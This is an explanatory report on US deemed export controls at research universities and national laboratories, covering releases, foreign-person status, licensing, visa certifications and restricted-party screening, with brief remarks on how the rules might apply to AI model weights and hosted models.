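# Deemed export controls at research universities and national laboratories, and what access controls for frontier AI models can borrow

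## What a deemed export is and whom the rule covers

A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which US law treats as an export to that person's country. The rule is part of US export control law, which limits the spread of weapons, civilian goods with military uses, and the knowledge needed to make either. It mostly affects universities, national laboratories and high-technology companies, where people from many countries do technical work together.

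Suppose an aerospace company gives a university laboratory its unpublished process for a heat-resistant coating, on condition that nobody publishes it. A professor then explains the powders, furnace temperature, and timing to a graduate student from India. If the process is on the government's control list and sending it to India would require a license, the professor needs a license before explaining it to the student, even though nothing is sent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), gives a similar example in *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, in which a university that accepts a company's proprietary technology under a nondisclosure agreement may need authorization before a foreign national sees it. If the professor had been doing ordinary research meant for open publication, the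 fundamental research exclusion would probably have kept the work outside export control.

The rule exists because people can take know-how out of the country in their heads. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* page says laboratory work "is an effective way to access sensitive technical information". A customs officer cannot find that knowledge when a student flies home, so the government applies the control when the student learns it.

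### What counts as a release

In the EAR, BIS defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, and also as the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The scope of the second part depends heavily on how BIS defines its terms.

Technology is the information needed to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, it can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation or something a visitor learns by looking. Knowledge of how to build or run a furnace may be technology, but the furnace itself is not. Programmers write source code, which other software turns into object code that a machine can execute. BIS leaves object code out of the deemed export definition, so a foreign student in Ohio can run a compiled copy of a controlled program without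 a deemed export, although emailing the same file to Germany would be an ordinary export. BIS does not give a reason in the definition, but the likely one is that running a compiled program teaches a person little about how it was built.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes that information on in speech or writing. A visitor who walks past a sealed furnace has seen a controlled machine but learned nothing controlled, so no release has occurred. *Above EAR99*, staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, lists open laboratories, lab notes, user manuals, technical diagrams and meetings as everyday ways that information is revealed. Letting a foreign national operate controlled equipment can also be a release if the operator learns enough of the technology for using it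 by doing so.

Computers complicate this, because a person may be able to reach a file without opening it. BIS has addressed part of the problem. Someone who can reach only a properly encrypted copy of controlled technology has not received a release. But anyone who hands over the password or decryption key, knowing that an unauthorized release will follow, needs the same authorization as for transferring the technology itself. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the release will occur, and BIS can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. A system administrator who gives a whole research group the password to a controlled folder, and deliberately avoids asking who is in the group, is not protected by that ignorance.

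### Who is a foreign person

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* give tourists, students, scholars, businesspeople, sailors, airline crews and diplomats as examples of foreign persons. Length of stay does not matter, so a researcher who has spent fifteen years in Boston on temporary visas is a foreign person, while a colleague who got a green card last month is not. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for defense articles and their technical data, treat the same individuals as foreign persons, according to the *Foreign person* entry in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

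BIS and State both exempt green-card holders and refugees by citing the immigration provision that bars employers from discriminating against certain groups on the basis of citizenship status. Because the lists match, employers do not have to treat people as foreign for export purposes when they must treat them like citizens in hiring. There is also a practical case for the exemption, since a permanent resident has a legal right to stay for good and a refugee has usually fled the government to which the technology would be deemed to go.

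A drawback of the rule is that coverage depends on legal status rather than risk. It doesn't cover a permanent resident who still collaborates closely with a military institute abroad, but it does cover a Norwegian postdoc with no such connection. The postdoc may notice nothing in practice, because releasing technology to them requires a license only if exporting the same technology to Norway would.

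The term "foreign person" also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. A foreign company's US-incorporated subsidiary is therefore not a foreign person, although many of the people who work for it may be.

### Which country the export goes to

A release of technology to a foreign person is treated as an export to a country, but the EAR and the ITAR have different rules for determining which one. Under the EAR, it is the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". For people with several nationalities, BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that, as a general policy, the status obtained last governs. The ITAR rule is wider. Stagg (2025), in *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes*, quotes it as covering every country in which the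 person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", so former citizenship counts but former permanent residency does not.

The law firm WSGR illustrates the difference with a citizen of Haiti who later becomes a citizen of Canada. The table shows how the rules treat that person, and how they would apply if the person had gained only residency. It also includes a change to the ITAR that the State Department has been planning since 2022.

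| The person | EAR | ITAR, with past citizenships counted | ITAR, under State's planned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian citizen who becomes Canadian and keeps both passports | Canada | Haiti and Canada | Haiti and Canada |
| The same person after renouncing Haitian citizenship | Canada | Haiti and Canada | Canada |
| Haitian citizen with permanent residency in Canada | Canada | Haiti and Canada | Haiti and Canada |

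Where the ITAR column lists two countries, the release is an export to both. The authorization must therefore cover both, and the destination with the stricter restrictions in effect determines whether the release is allowed. An engineer who gave up a Chinese or Iranian passport decades ago can be excluded from a defense project that an otherwise identical colleague born in Toronto can work on.

The State Department (2022) proposed to stop counting former citizenships because it did not think a release should automatically be treated as an export to a country where the recipient no longer holds citizenship. It also wanted to open ITAR work to more people with former citizenships. WSGR adds that counting them had put companies abroad at risk of breaking anti-discrimination and human rights laws in Australia, Canada and the European Union, some of which bar employers from asking about nationality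 at all. Stagg reports that by September 2025 State's regulatory agenda listed the change as an interim final rule. Former citizenships still count until such a rule takes effect.

It isn't obvious which approach is better. The ITAR rule is more cautious. A renounced citizenship is weak evidence of a person's present loyalties, but a government can still put pressure on relatives who stayed behind. The EAR rule is easier to apply but also easier to get around, because it treats a national of a restricted country who obtains residency in a friendlier one as belonging to the friendlier one.

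### Agencies and penalties

BIS covers a broad range of civilian and dual-use technology. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), in the State Department, runs the ITAR, which apply to items on the US Munitions List and related technical data. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Department of Energy controls technology related to producing special nuclear material, under rules known as Part 810, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls reactor equipment. The EAR do not cover items that one of these other agencies controls exclusively. The first question for a university is therefore which agency's rules apply, and a large engineering school or national laboratory can easily have projects under all four agencies' rules.

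Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each willful violation of the EAR. The Arms Export Control Act sets the same maximums for the ITAR. Each willful violation of the nuclear rules can bring ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

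Civil penalties do not depend on intent. Under the EAR, the maximum is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum that rises with inflation, whichever is larger. PolicyRisk, an unofficial compliance site, puts the fixed sum at approximately $377,700 for 2026. The fixed sum is above $1.2 million under the ITAR and somewhat over $100,000 under Part 810. In deemed export cases the fixed sum usually sets the maximum, because a conversation in a laboratory has no sale price. BIS tells applicants for deemed export licenses to enter a nominal value, usually one dollar per person.

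### How the rule took its present form

The Commerce Department gave the rule its modern form in 1994. Before then, sharing information with a foreign national in the United States counted as an export only if the speaker knew or intended that the information would go abroad. The 1994 change removed that condition. The wording was imprecise in places. In 2001, for example, BIS still described the destination as the foreign national's "home country or countries", which did not settle which country counted for a dual national.

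In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general, worried about people who acquire a new citizenship on their way to the United States, recommended that BIS apply the rule by country of birth. Universities and companies objected strongly, and in 2006 BIS dropped the idea and set up a Deemed Export Advisory Committee under Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin. The committee concluded in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it, but BIS kept it. The committee had wanted a much shorter list of technologies with stronger protection around them. It had also wanted trusted institutions to be able to share technology internally without a license for each person, and individuals to be judged by their actual ties and conduct as well as their passports.

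BIS changed the wording in 2016, and the new definitions took effect on September 1. The EAR and the ITAR had developed separately for decades under two agencies, and BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that the two often used different words, or the same words differently, for similar purposes. A foreign national's visual inspection of US equipment, which used to be a release in itself, now counts only if it reveals something. BIS also deleted a third route to release. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) had still included the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States, which, read literally, could apply to a former student for an entire career. BIS also proposed new wording for the exemption on classroom teaching, but twenty-seven commenters warned that it could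 bring advanced courses under the EAR. BIS had not intended that and kept the old text.

Two years later, Congress put the principle into statute. The Export Control Reform Act defines an export to include releases to foreign persons in the United States (text reprinted by CustomsMobile).

### Holding an AI model and using one

Distinguishing an AI model from access to it helps show how these definitions might apply to artificial intelligence. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement, train it further, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Others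 keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the use of the model, which is then called a hosted model. Customers use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. Because the provider's machines do the computing and send back only the answer, the provider can record each request, refuse it, or close the account.

BIS has already tried to control the first kind of access. In January 2025 it created a new entry on its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though its definition of "model weights" still referred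 to 4E091 in August 2026. The E in the code means that BIS classifies weights as technology; software entries have a D. Technology is a slightly odd category for weights, since a person can run them, much like object code, without learning how the developer produced them. The developer's training software and unpublished methods are easier to classify. The software is source code, the methods are technology in the ordinary sense of the EAR, and both would fall under the deemed export rule if they were on the control list.

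Using a hosted model is harder to classify. A customer who asks one to tidy up a spreadsheet receives only its output, much as a student in the coating laboratory might be given a finished sample without being taught the process. But a capable model can also explain how to make a controlled material, and that answer may itself be technology, regardless of who or what wrote it. The legal dispute around the June 2026 order on two Claude models, which Anthropic develops and hosts, is over whether use alone can ever be a release.

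## Deciding what is controlled and when a license is needed

A foreign researcher may need a license only if a project involves controlled technology, so the university has to determine whether it does before the researcher starts. Most research universities assign this to an export control office, which relies largely on the proposal, the contract and the equipment list. If the office finds controlled technology and no exclusion covers the project, it must either keep the researcher away from that technology under a technology control plan or apply for a license.

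In a hypothetical project, a company that builds vacuum furnaces pays a materials science laboratory to study how certain alloys crack at high temperatures. The company also lends the laboratory a furnace whose export BIS controls, along with its confidential service manual. The professor wants to publish the results and hire a postdoc who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa.

### Intake and contract review

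The office usually starts with a questionnaire for the professor. Typical questions are who is paying, whether anyone can hold back the results, whether a company or agency is supplying equipment or information in confidence, whether anything will leave the country, and who will do the work. Here the answers raise two concerns, the manual and the postdoc's citizenship. The office will also screen the postdoc's name against government lists, but finding no match doesn't settle whether the manual is controlled.

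A reviewer then reads the contract, because professors often don't know exactly what terms the university has accepted. The reviewer looks mainly for limits on publication and on who may take part. Either can disqualify the project from the fundamental research exclusion, which lets most university laboratories ignore export controls most of the time.

### The fundamental research exclusion

The exclusion comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting useful science from open American campuses. The directive made it policy to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work rather than restrict it by other means. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* guidance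 still cites the directive when it explains the term to staff.

BIS put the idea into the EAR at 15 CFR 734.8, which defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Technology or software that arises during such research, or results from it, is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The words "arises during" cover the data and half-finished ideas that people discuss at a group meeting months before any paper exists. The exclusion doesn't depend on nationality, and BIS's brochure for researchers, *How do export controls impact universities?*, notes that companies can do fundamental research too.

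Research counts as intended for publication if the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. A sponsor may still review drafts first, but only to protect patent rights, with no more than a temporary delay, or to check that they don't accidentally disclose its own proprietary information. The exclusion still applies if the furnace company's contract gives it 45 days to read each paper for those purposes, but it does not apply if the contract requires the company's consent to publish, even if the company has never refused consent.

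Research that began under publication limits qualifies for the exclusion once all the limits have expired or the sponsor has lifted them. Until then, any conversation about the results in front of a foreign colleague could be a release. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by deciding to keep a result proprietary.

A bar on foreign staff has a similar effect. Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. BIS is a little more lenient about research that the US government funds. It lists limits on the participation of non-US citizens as an example of national security controls, and treats the results as fundamental research if the researchers have satisfied all such controls and are free to publish. Common clauses that merely remind the university to obey export control law do not count as such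 controls. The ITAR version, which Stony Brook University reprints for its staff, is stricter. University research stops being fundamental if the university accepts other restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply.

Results that lose the exclusion become subject to the EAR, and the office has to classify them like any other technology. This does not in itself mean that anyone needs a license, and many results would be uncontrolled for most countries.

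### Why the exclusion does not cover the manual

Even if the contract lets the laboratory publish everything it discovers, the postdoc may not be free to read the service manual. BIS says in a note to the rule that the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology released to researchers so that they can conduct fundamental research. The laboratory did not discover what is in the manual, and the company does not intend to publish it. Without this limit, a company could free any secret process from control by giving it to a professor to use in fundamental research.

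BIS's brochure shows this as a diagram of a project's inputs and outputs. Published information is not subject to the EAR, whether it goes into the project or comes out as results. Controlled technology and physical goods going in are subject to the EAR, as are withheld results and physical goods coming out. If the laboratory builds a new alloy component and wants to mail it to a partner in Beijing, the office has to check the component's classification, even though the paper describing it can go anywhere.

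Instruction in a catalog course has its own exclusion from the EAR, with a similar gap. In the brochure, BIS tells a professor who teaches a graduate course on very high-speed integrated circuits to a class with many foreign students that no license is needed. But the same professor could need one to show those students a sponsor's confidential design file in a laboratory.

### Classifying the furnace and the manual

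The office now has to classify what the company is supplying. BIS lists controlled items on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad field and the letter gives the type of item. In 3A090, which covers advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods. The code 3B090 covered chipmaking equipment, 4A090 covers computers that contain the advanced chips, and 4D090 covers software for those computers. The letter E marks technology entries.

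Each entry sets technical thresholds and gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The office checks which of those reasons apply to the destination country, so the same ECCN can require a license for China but not for Germany. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99 and can go to most destinations without a license, unless the user or purpose is restricted. Much ordinary laboratory equipment is EAR99.

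The furnace and its manual need separate classifications, because one is equipment and the other is technology. The manual is easy to overlook because it is a PDF, with no equipment label or serial number. The quickest way to get both classifications is to ask the company, which has to know the codes for its own exports. If the company is unsure, it can ask BIS for a formal classification.

### Operating an instrument and learning its technology

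Operating a controlled instrument usually releases no controlled technology. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that a foreign person in the United States can operate an EAR-controlled item without a license, because access to hardware is not access to technology. The postdoc can load samples, set a temperature and take readings without learning how the company designed the furnace or how to rebuild it.

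Training and manuals are harder to classify, and the answer often depends on BIS's definition of "use", which is "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing". BIS explains in its deemed export FAQs that information is "use" technology for deemed export licensing only if it covers all six activities. Someone who learns to run and clean the furnace learns about two of them at most. Even information that covers all six is controlled only if it is "required" for the listed item, which excludes general knowledge about vacuum pumps, for example.

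The six-part test applies where an entry on the control list covers "use" technology as a whole. Some entries name single activities instead, such as operation or repair, and then information about that one activity is enough. Pittsburgh warns its staff that one element can trigger a license requirement under the 600 series, a group of entries for military items that moved from the ITAR to the EAR. The test also does not apply to technology for developing or producing an item. A single drawing that shows how the company makes its heating elements could be production technology by itself.

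Under this definition, a person could learn to operate, install, maintain and repair a machine and still not have its "use" technology. In 2004, the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended that BIS change "and" to "or" in the definition. Universities were relieved when BIS decided against it, because the change could have required licenses for routine training on thousands of shared instruments.

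If the relevant technology entry for the furnace project covers production and "use" and requires a license for China, the office would reach these results.

| Part of the project | License for the postdoc? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the cracking experiments | No | Fundamental research, free to publish |
| Running the furnace | No | Operation reveals no controlled technology |
| The manual's operating chapter | No | Covers one of the six elements of "use" |
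| The whole manual, from installation to refurbishing | Yes | Covers all six elements |
| Drawings for making the heating elements | Yes | Production technology |

The simplest solution is to give the postdoc the operating chapter and restrict access to the rest, with a control plan that records who can open it. The plan would have to cover the whole appointment, because a colleague who explains installation in March and overhaul in October may eventually supply all six elements. If the research depends on the postdoc rebuilding the furnace, the university has to seek a license.

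### Applying for a license

The first step is to check for a license exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual license when certain conditions hold. One exception lets US universities release some technology to their own full-time employees, and another covers some technology for nationals of friendlier countries who give written assurances. Neither covers a Chinese citizen, so this university has to apply for a license.

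The university files one application for each person. The application identifies the technology by ECCN and explains what the person will do with it and how the university will limit their access to other technology. It also includes the person's résumé, because the government judges the person's education, past employers and likely future as well as the technology.

BIS then has nine calendar days for a first review, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 study by the think tank CSIS. The licensing officer checks that the application is complete and the ECCN is right, looks at the stated purpose and the people involved, and considers any advice from BIS's enforcement staff. BIS may refer the case to the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which have 30 days to recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If the agencies disagree,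 the case moves to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. The clock stops in a few situations, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

Officials seem to follow these steps. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) examined a sample of 76 of the 17,801 licenses for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none that broke the rules. This is decent evidence that BIS handles applications properly, but the auditors did not try to measure whether the technology stayed where it was supposed to.

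An approval usually comes with conditions. For the postdoc, these might limit which parts of the manual are open, forbid passing them on, and require the university to keep its control plan in force. Conditions matter more here than for a shipment, because BIS can check whether a machine is still in the factory that ordered it but cannot inspect what a person remembers. *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, says officials at the other departments reported that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard license terms. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult first.

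While the application is pending, the postdoc has to stay away from the controlled parts of the manual. They can start work on everything else.

### How long it takes

In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that fiscal year. The average in 2023 was 38 days. BIS points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025, but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so the shutdown cannot explain most of the increase.

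A rise in the number of applications cannot explain the jump from 38 to 60 days either. BIS decided 189,814 applications in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, or about 38,000 a year. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, calculated that the 2025 total was 20% below the average for 2019 to 2023. Warren blamed BIS's current leadership and the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff. Both may well have made things worse, but the jump came before them. GAO's figures suggest that flat staffing is an older cause. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the government added large new controls on Russia and China.

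These figures cover all exports, and BIS's licensing totals do not separate out deemed exports. The best evidence on deemed exports is thin. CSIS surveyed 31 firms between January and March 2026, and some complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. More than half of those who answered reported average waits of over 180 days for licenses of all kinds. Firms that named China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, against 135 for the others, though the second group had only seven firms. CSIS recruited the firms through trade associations that want faster licensing, about two-thirds of them were in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply.

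Even so, the survey and the official average can both be right. BIS averages only finished applications, so an easy case that took three weeks lowers the average, while a hard one still pending after ten months isn't counted yet. A university hiring a Chinese citizen should probably plan for something closer to the survey's figures. A 62-day wait uses up about a twelfth of a two-year appointment. A 210-day wait uses up more than a quarter, and by then many laboratories would have given the work to someone else.

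### The October 2022 exemption for chip technology

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and items for supercomputers (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). A company needed a license to send the new categories of chips or equipment to China, and BIS would presume that it should refuse. But BIS exempted deemed exports from the new requirement, so a US chip company could show a Chinese engineer in California technology that it could not email to Shanghai without a license.

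If the company in the invented project made chip-production tools instead of furnaces, the exemption might let the postdoc read the entire manual. But the exemption applies to the regional stability controls, as a question-and-answer article in the National Law Review explains, so the release could still need a license if the technology were also controlled for another reason, such as national security.

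BIS decided on the exemption after discussing it with the National Security Council and getting clearance from the Defense, State and Energy Departments. BIS officials argued that the benefit of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese nationals would unlawfully take the technology home. They also thought companies had enough reason to protect the technology themselves, since a leak could ruin them commercially and expose them to prosecution.

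In an October 2023 alert about the exemption, *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports*, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned that BIS was relying on companies' internal controls without checking whether they worked. The license process would have given BIS the information to judge each person's suitability, and nothing had replaced it. The office asked BIS to plan for the risk the exemption created but did not ask it to reverse the exemption.

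BIS responded by asking for public comments. Most supported the exemption and said that licensing would make it harder to recruit skilled people and force out experienced employees. BIS kept the exemption and declined to write a plan. In the 2024 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General objected that BIS had asked the public about the exemption but not about a plan, so the comments could not justify not having one. In August 2024 BIS agreed to take further steps, starting with more outreach to the companies.

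The inspector general has the stronger argument, although neither side offered much evidence. The alert did not cite an actual leak through the exemption, and BIS could not show that company controls prevent one. A chip company has strong reasons to guard its trade secrets, but it does not bear the military harm from a leak, so it will tend to spend less on prevention than the government would like. Occasional audits of companies' controls would have tested BIS's assumption and cost much less than licensing every engineer.

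BIS's regulations still contained the exemption for chip-making equipment in February 2025. BIS amended the same section in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which extended chip controls to five more countries and to some overseas data centers. BIS mentioned no change for deemed exports in its summary of the rule. The rule did formally remove ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for AI model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list.

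## Finding out who is a foreign person and who poses a risk

The university classified the furnace manual and learned that a Chinese citizen would need a license to read all of it. It now has to find out which people in the laboratory would need one. That depends on their citizenship and immigration status, which a passport or green card usually shows. No document shows whether a particular person is likely to pass the technology on. Universities put most of their effort into citizenship because the law makes licensing depend on it and because they can check it.

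### When a university learns someone's nationality

Nationality usually comes up at one of five moments.

| Moment | What the university finds out |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Whether the candidate is a foreign person, if the job involves controlled items |
| Visa sponsorship | Citizenship, from the passport and the petition |
| Visitor request | Name, country and home institution, from the host department |
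| Award set-up | Whether the contract restricts foreign staff, and who will work on the project |
| Equipment access | The nationality of each person allowed to reach a controlled item |

Different offices do these checks. The University of Arizona's *Restricted Party Screening User Guide* (2025) makes departments responsible for checking job candidates, foreign visiting scholars and international graduate students, while the contracts office checks sponsors and subcontractors. The export control office checks the staff of projects it already knows are controlled. A department administrator may therefore know that the postdoc is Chinese, and a contracts officer may know that the furnace company supplied a confidential manual, without either connecting the two facts.

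A technology control plan can close this gap. According to UNC Greensboro's *Deemed Exports and Equipment* page, the university's plan records the identity and nationality of everyone with access to the controlled item, and each person must agree to its terms before getting access. But the university writes a plan only after someone has noticed the controlled technology.

University forms also tend to record too little about nationality. Arizona State University's *I-129 Petition for a Non-Immigrant Worker Export Compliance Questionnaire* (2025) has one line for country of citizenship and no place for permanent residency in another country, which can determine the destination under the EAR, or for former citizenships, which count under the ITAR. A reviewer might spot either on the attached résumé, but should ask if the project falls under the ITAR.

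### The certification in the visa petition

The most formal check comes when an employer petitions for a work visa by filing Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Since February 2011, Part 6 of the form has contained an export control certification, which employers complete for four kinds of status: H-1B, the usual one for foreign professionals; H-1B1, a version for citizens of Chile and Singapore; L-1, for transfers within a company; and O-1A, for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science.

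Carnegie Mellon University's *H-1B Visa Reviews* page traces Part 6 to two government reports. In 2002, GAO found that the Commerce Department was not coordinating enough with the immigration service to track foreign nationals who changed status to take jobs involving controlled technology. In 2004, several departments' inspectors general found that immigration officials did not consider the protection of such technology when deciding on those changes.

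In Part 6, the employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR, then ticks a box to state either that it needs no license to release the technology the worker will receive, or that it needs one and will keep the worker away from the technology until it has the license. The employer signs the petition under penalty of perjury, as the law firm Cyrus D. Mehta & Partners (2011) warned when the certification was new.

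The person who signs for the university rarely knows what happens in a particular laboratory, so universities collect internal signatures first. The University of Arizona's *I-129 Export Control Checklist* (2025) contains ten yes-or-no questions for the supervisor, including whether the project has publication limits, a defense sponsor or a control plan, and whether the applicant will have access to controlled technology. The supervisor signs, and a dean or department head approves. If any answer is "yes", the form goes to the export control office. If every answer is "no", the supervisor can select the "no license" option and send the papers directly to the international office.

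Arizona State requires signatures from the supervisor and the department chair. Its export control staff then review every case before a staff member signs the certification. At Central Connecticut State University, deans complete the certification after consulting department chairs, according to the university's *Deemed Export Rule* page.

Arizona's procedure is faster, but it relies on the supervisor to recognize controlled technology. A professor who thinks of the furnace manual as an ordinary PDF could answer "no" to every question in good faith, and nobody with export training would have to look at the form. Arizona State's procedure is more likely to identify the manual as controlled, because the supervisor has to describe any proprietary information the applicant will receive and a specialist reads the answer.

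Either way, the certification misses many people. Employers do not complete it for students on F-1 visas or visiting scholars on J-1 visas, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *USCIS Form I-129 Petition for Non-immigrant Worker* page. If the postdoc came on a J-1, the university would need the same license to show them the manual but would not have to certify anything. The certification is also based on the work the employer expects the worker to do. A worker who moves to another project two years later may need a new review, and the university may not notice until the visa comes up for renewal.

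### What an employer may ask

An employer can't avoid these gaps by asking everyone for a passport. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from choosing workers by citizenship, immigration status or national origin, and from demanding particular documents when they verify permission to work. Employers do that verification on another form, the I-9, and workers choose which acceptable documents to show. A driver's license and a Social Security card are enough, and they don't reveal the worker's citizenship.

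The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers to keep the export control check separate from the Form I-9 process. It says they should check only workers whose jobs involve controlled items, explain why they are asking, and store any copies of documents apart from the I-9 files. It also notes that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains hiring requirements, so employers should not cite them as a reason to hire only citizens.

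General Motors made green-card holders show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, and for almost two years it combined its export check with the I-9 process. The company settled with the Justice Department for $365,000 in civil penalties. The passports would not have helped with export compliance, since green-card holders are not foreign persons.

Other employers have defined the permitted group too narrowly. Aero Precision, a firearm manufacturer, screened out refugees and people with asylum, although the ITAR treat them like citizens. It agreed to retrain its staff and accept monitoring by the Justice Department. In an earlier case, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 over its hiring restrictions, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls*.

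Enforcement has continued. The Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* include a March 2026 letter to a Miami manufacturer that had given incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person. Since 2025 the department has also revived an initiative against employers who discriminate against US workers. In 2026 it announced its ninth settlement under the initiative, with a penalty of $255,420.

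The simplest lawful approach is probably to show people in controlled jobs a list of all the US-person groups, ask whether they belong to any of them, and ask about countries only if they say no. This works less well in a shared laboratory. Someone whose own job involves nothing controlled may still overhear a conversation about the furnace, and the guidance discourages asking that person for documents. The university then has to control the room or the conversation.

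The immigration law gives the postdoc little protection against decisions based on citizenship, because the groups it protects from such decisions do not include researchers on temporary visas.

### Checking a name against the lists

Restricted-party screening checks for particular people and organizations on government lists, whatever their nationality. The lists include Americans, and a match can stop a transaction that involves no controlled technology.

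Staff at Arizona and Berkeley Lab start screening by entering a name, a country and the reason for the check into Visual Compliance, a commercial program. Arizona also screens the places where a job candidate has studied or worked, going back ten years for people from sanctioned or restricted countries and six years for everyone else. For large institutions, screeners have to identify the specific part involved. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, has more than 150 branches, institutes and facilities, and the US government has sanctioned only some of them.

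The program compares the name with government lists. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* combines the main lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury Departments and is updated every morning. The consequences of a match depend on the list. A person on the Denied Persons List has lost export privileges, so the university must not take part in any dealing that would break the denial order. An organization on the Entity List can trigger a license requirement for items that would otherwise need none. The Unverified List names users whom BIS could not verify in earlier transactions, and the university has to resolve that doubt before it goes ahead.

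Names often vary between records, so the program can also look for near matches. According to Berkeley Lab's *Restricted Party Screening Guide*, an exact search finds only identical spellings, apart from a few adjustments. A fuzzy search allows for typing errors on a scale from 1 to 4, and would match "Wayne Smyth" to "Wayne Smith". A phonetic search finds names that sound alike, but it never changes the first letter, so a search for "Qaddafi" would miss "Gaddafi". This is a serious weakness for names transliterated from other alphabets.

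Institutions haven't settled on the best way to search. Arizona tells its staff to include a middle name or initial if they know it. Berkeley Lab, using the same program, tells its staff to leave middle names out because the government lists are inconsistent about them. Including a middle name helps a reviewer dismiss a false match but can also hide a true one, and neither institution reports having tested its choice.

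In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested fuzzy matching on true and false variants of 260 sanctioned organizations' names and 429 street addresses. For Mellat Insurance Company, "Mellat Ins. Co." was a true variant and "Mellot Insurance Corp." a false one. Common fuzzy methods gave the true and false variants similar average scores, so no cut-off could separate them well. Large language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches.

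The models were more than 10,000 times slower, which matters for a bank processing payments but hardly at all for a university checking a job candidate. More importantly, Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because judging transliterations was beyond the scope of their study. Their results support using language models to check a candidate's past employers, but don't show how well the models would do with the candidate's own name.

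### Clearing a false match

PSU, a public university, warns on its *Restricted Party Screening* page that most matches are false, especially for individuals. A person has to review each match by opening the list entry and comparing the spelling, date of birth, location and occupation. In one of Arizona's training examples, a woman has exactly the same name as someone on a list, but the listed date of birth and physical description don't fit her, so the screener can clear the match and record the reason. Addresses are good evidence for companies but weaker for individuals, who move.

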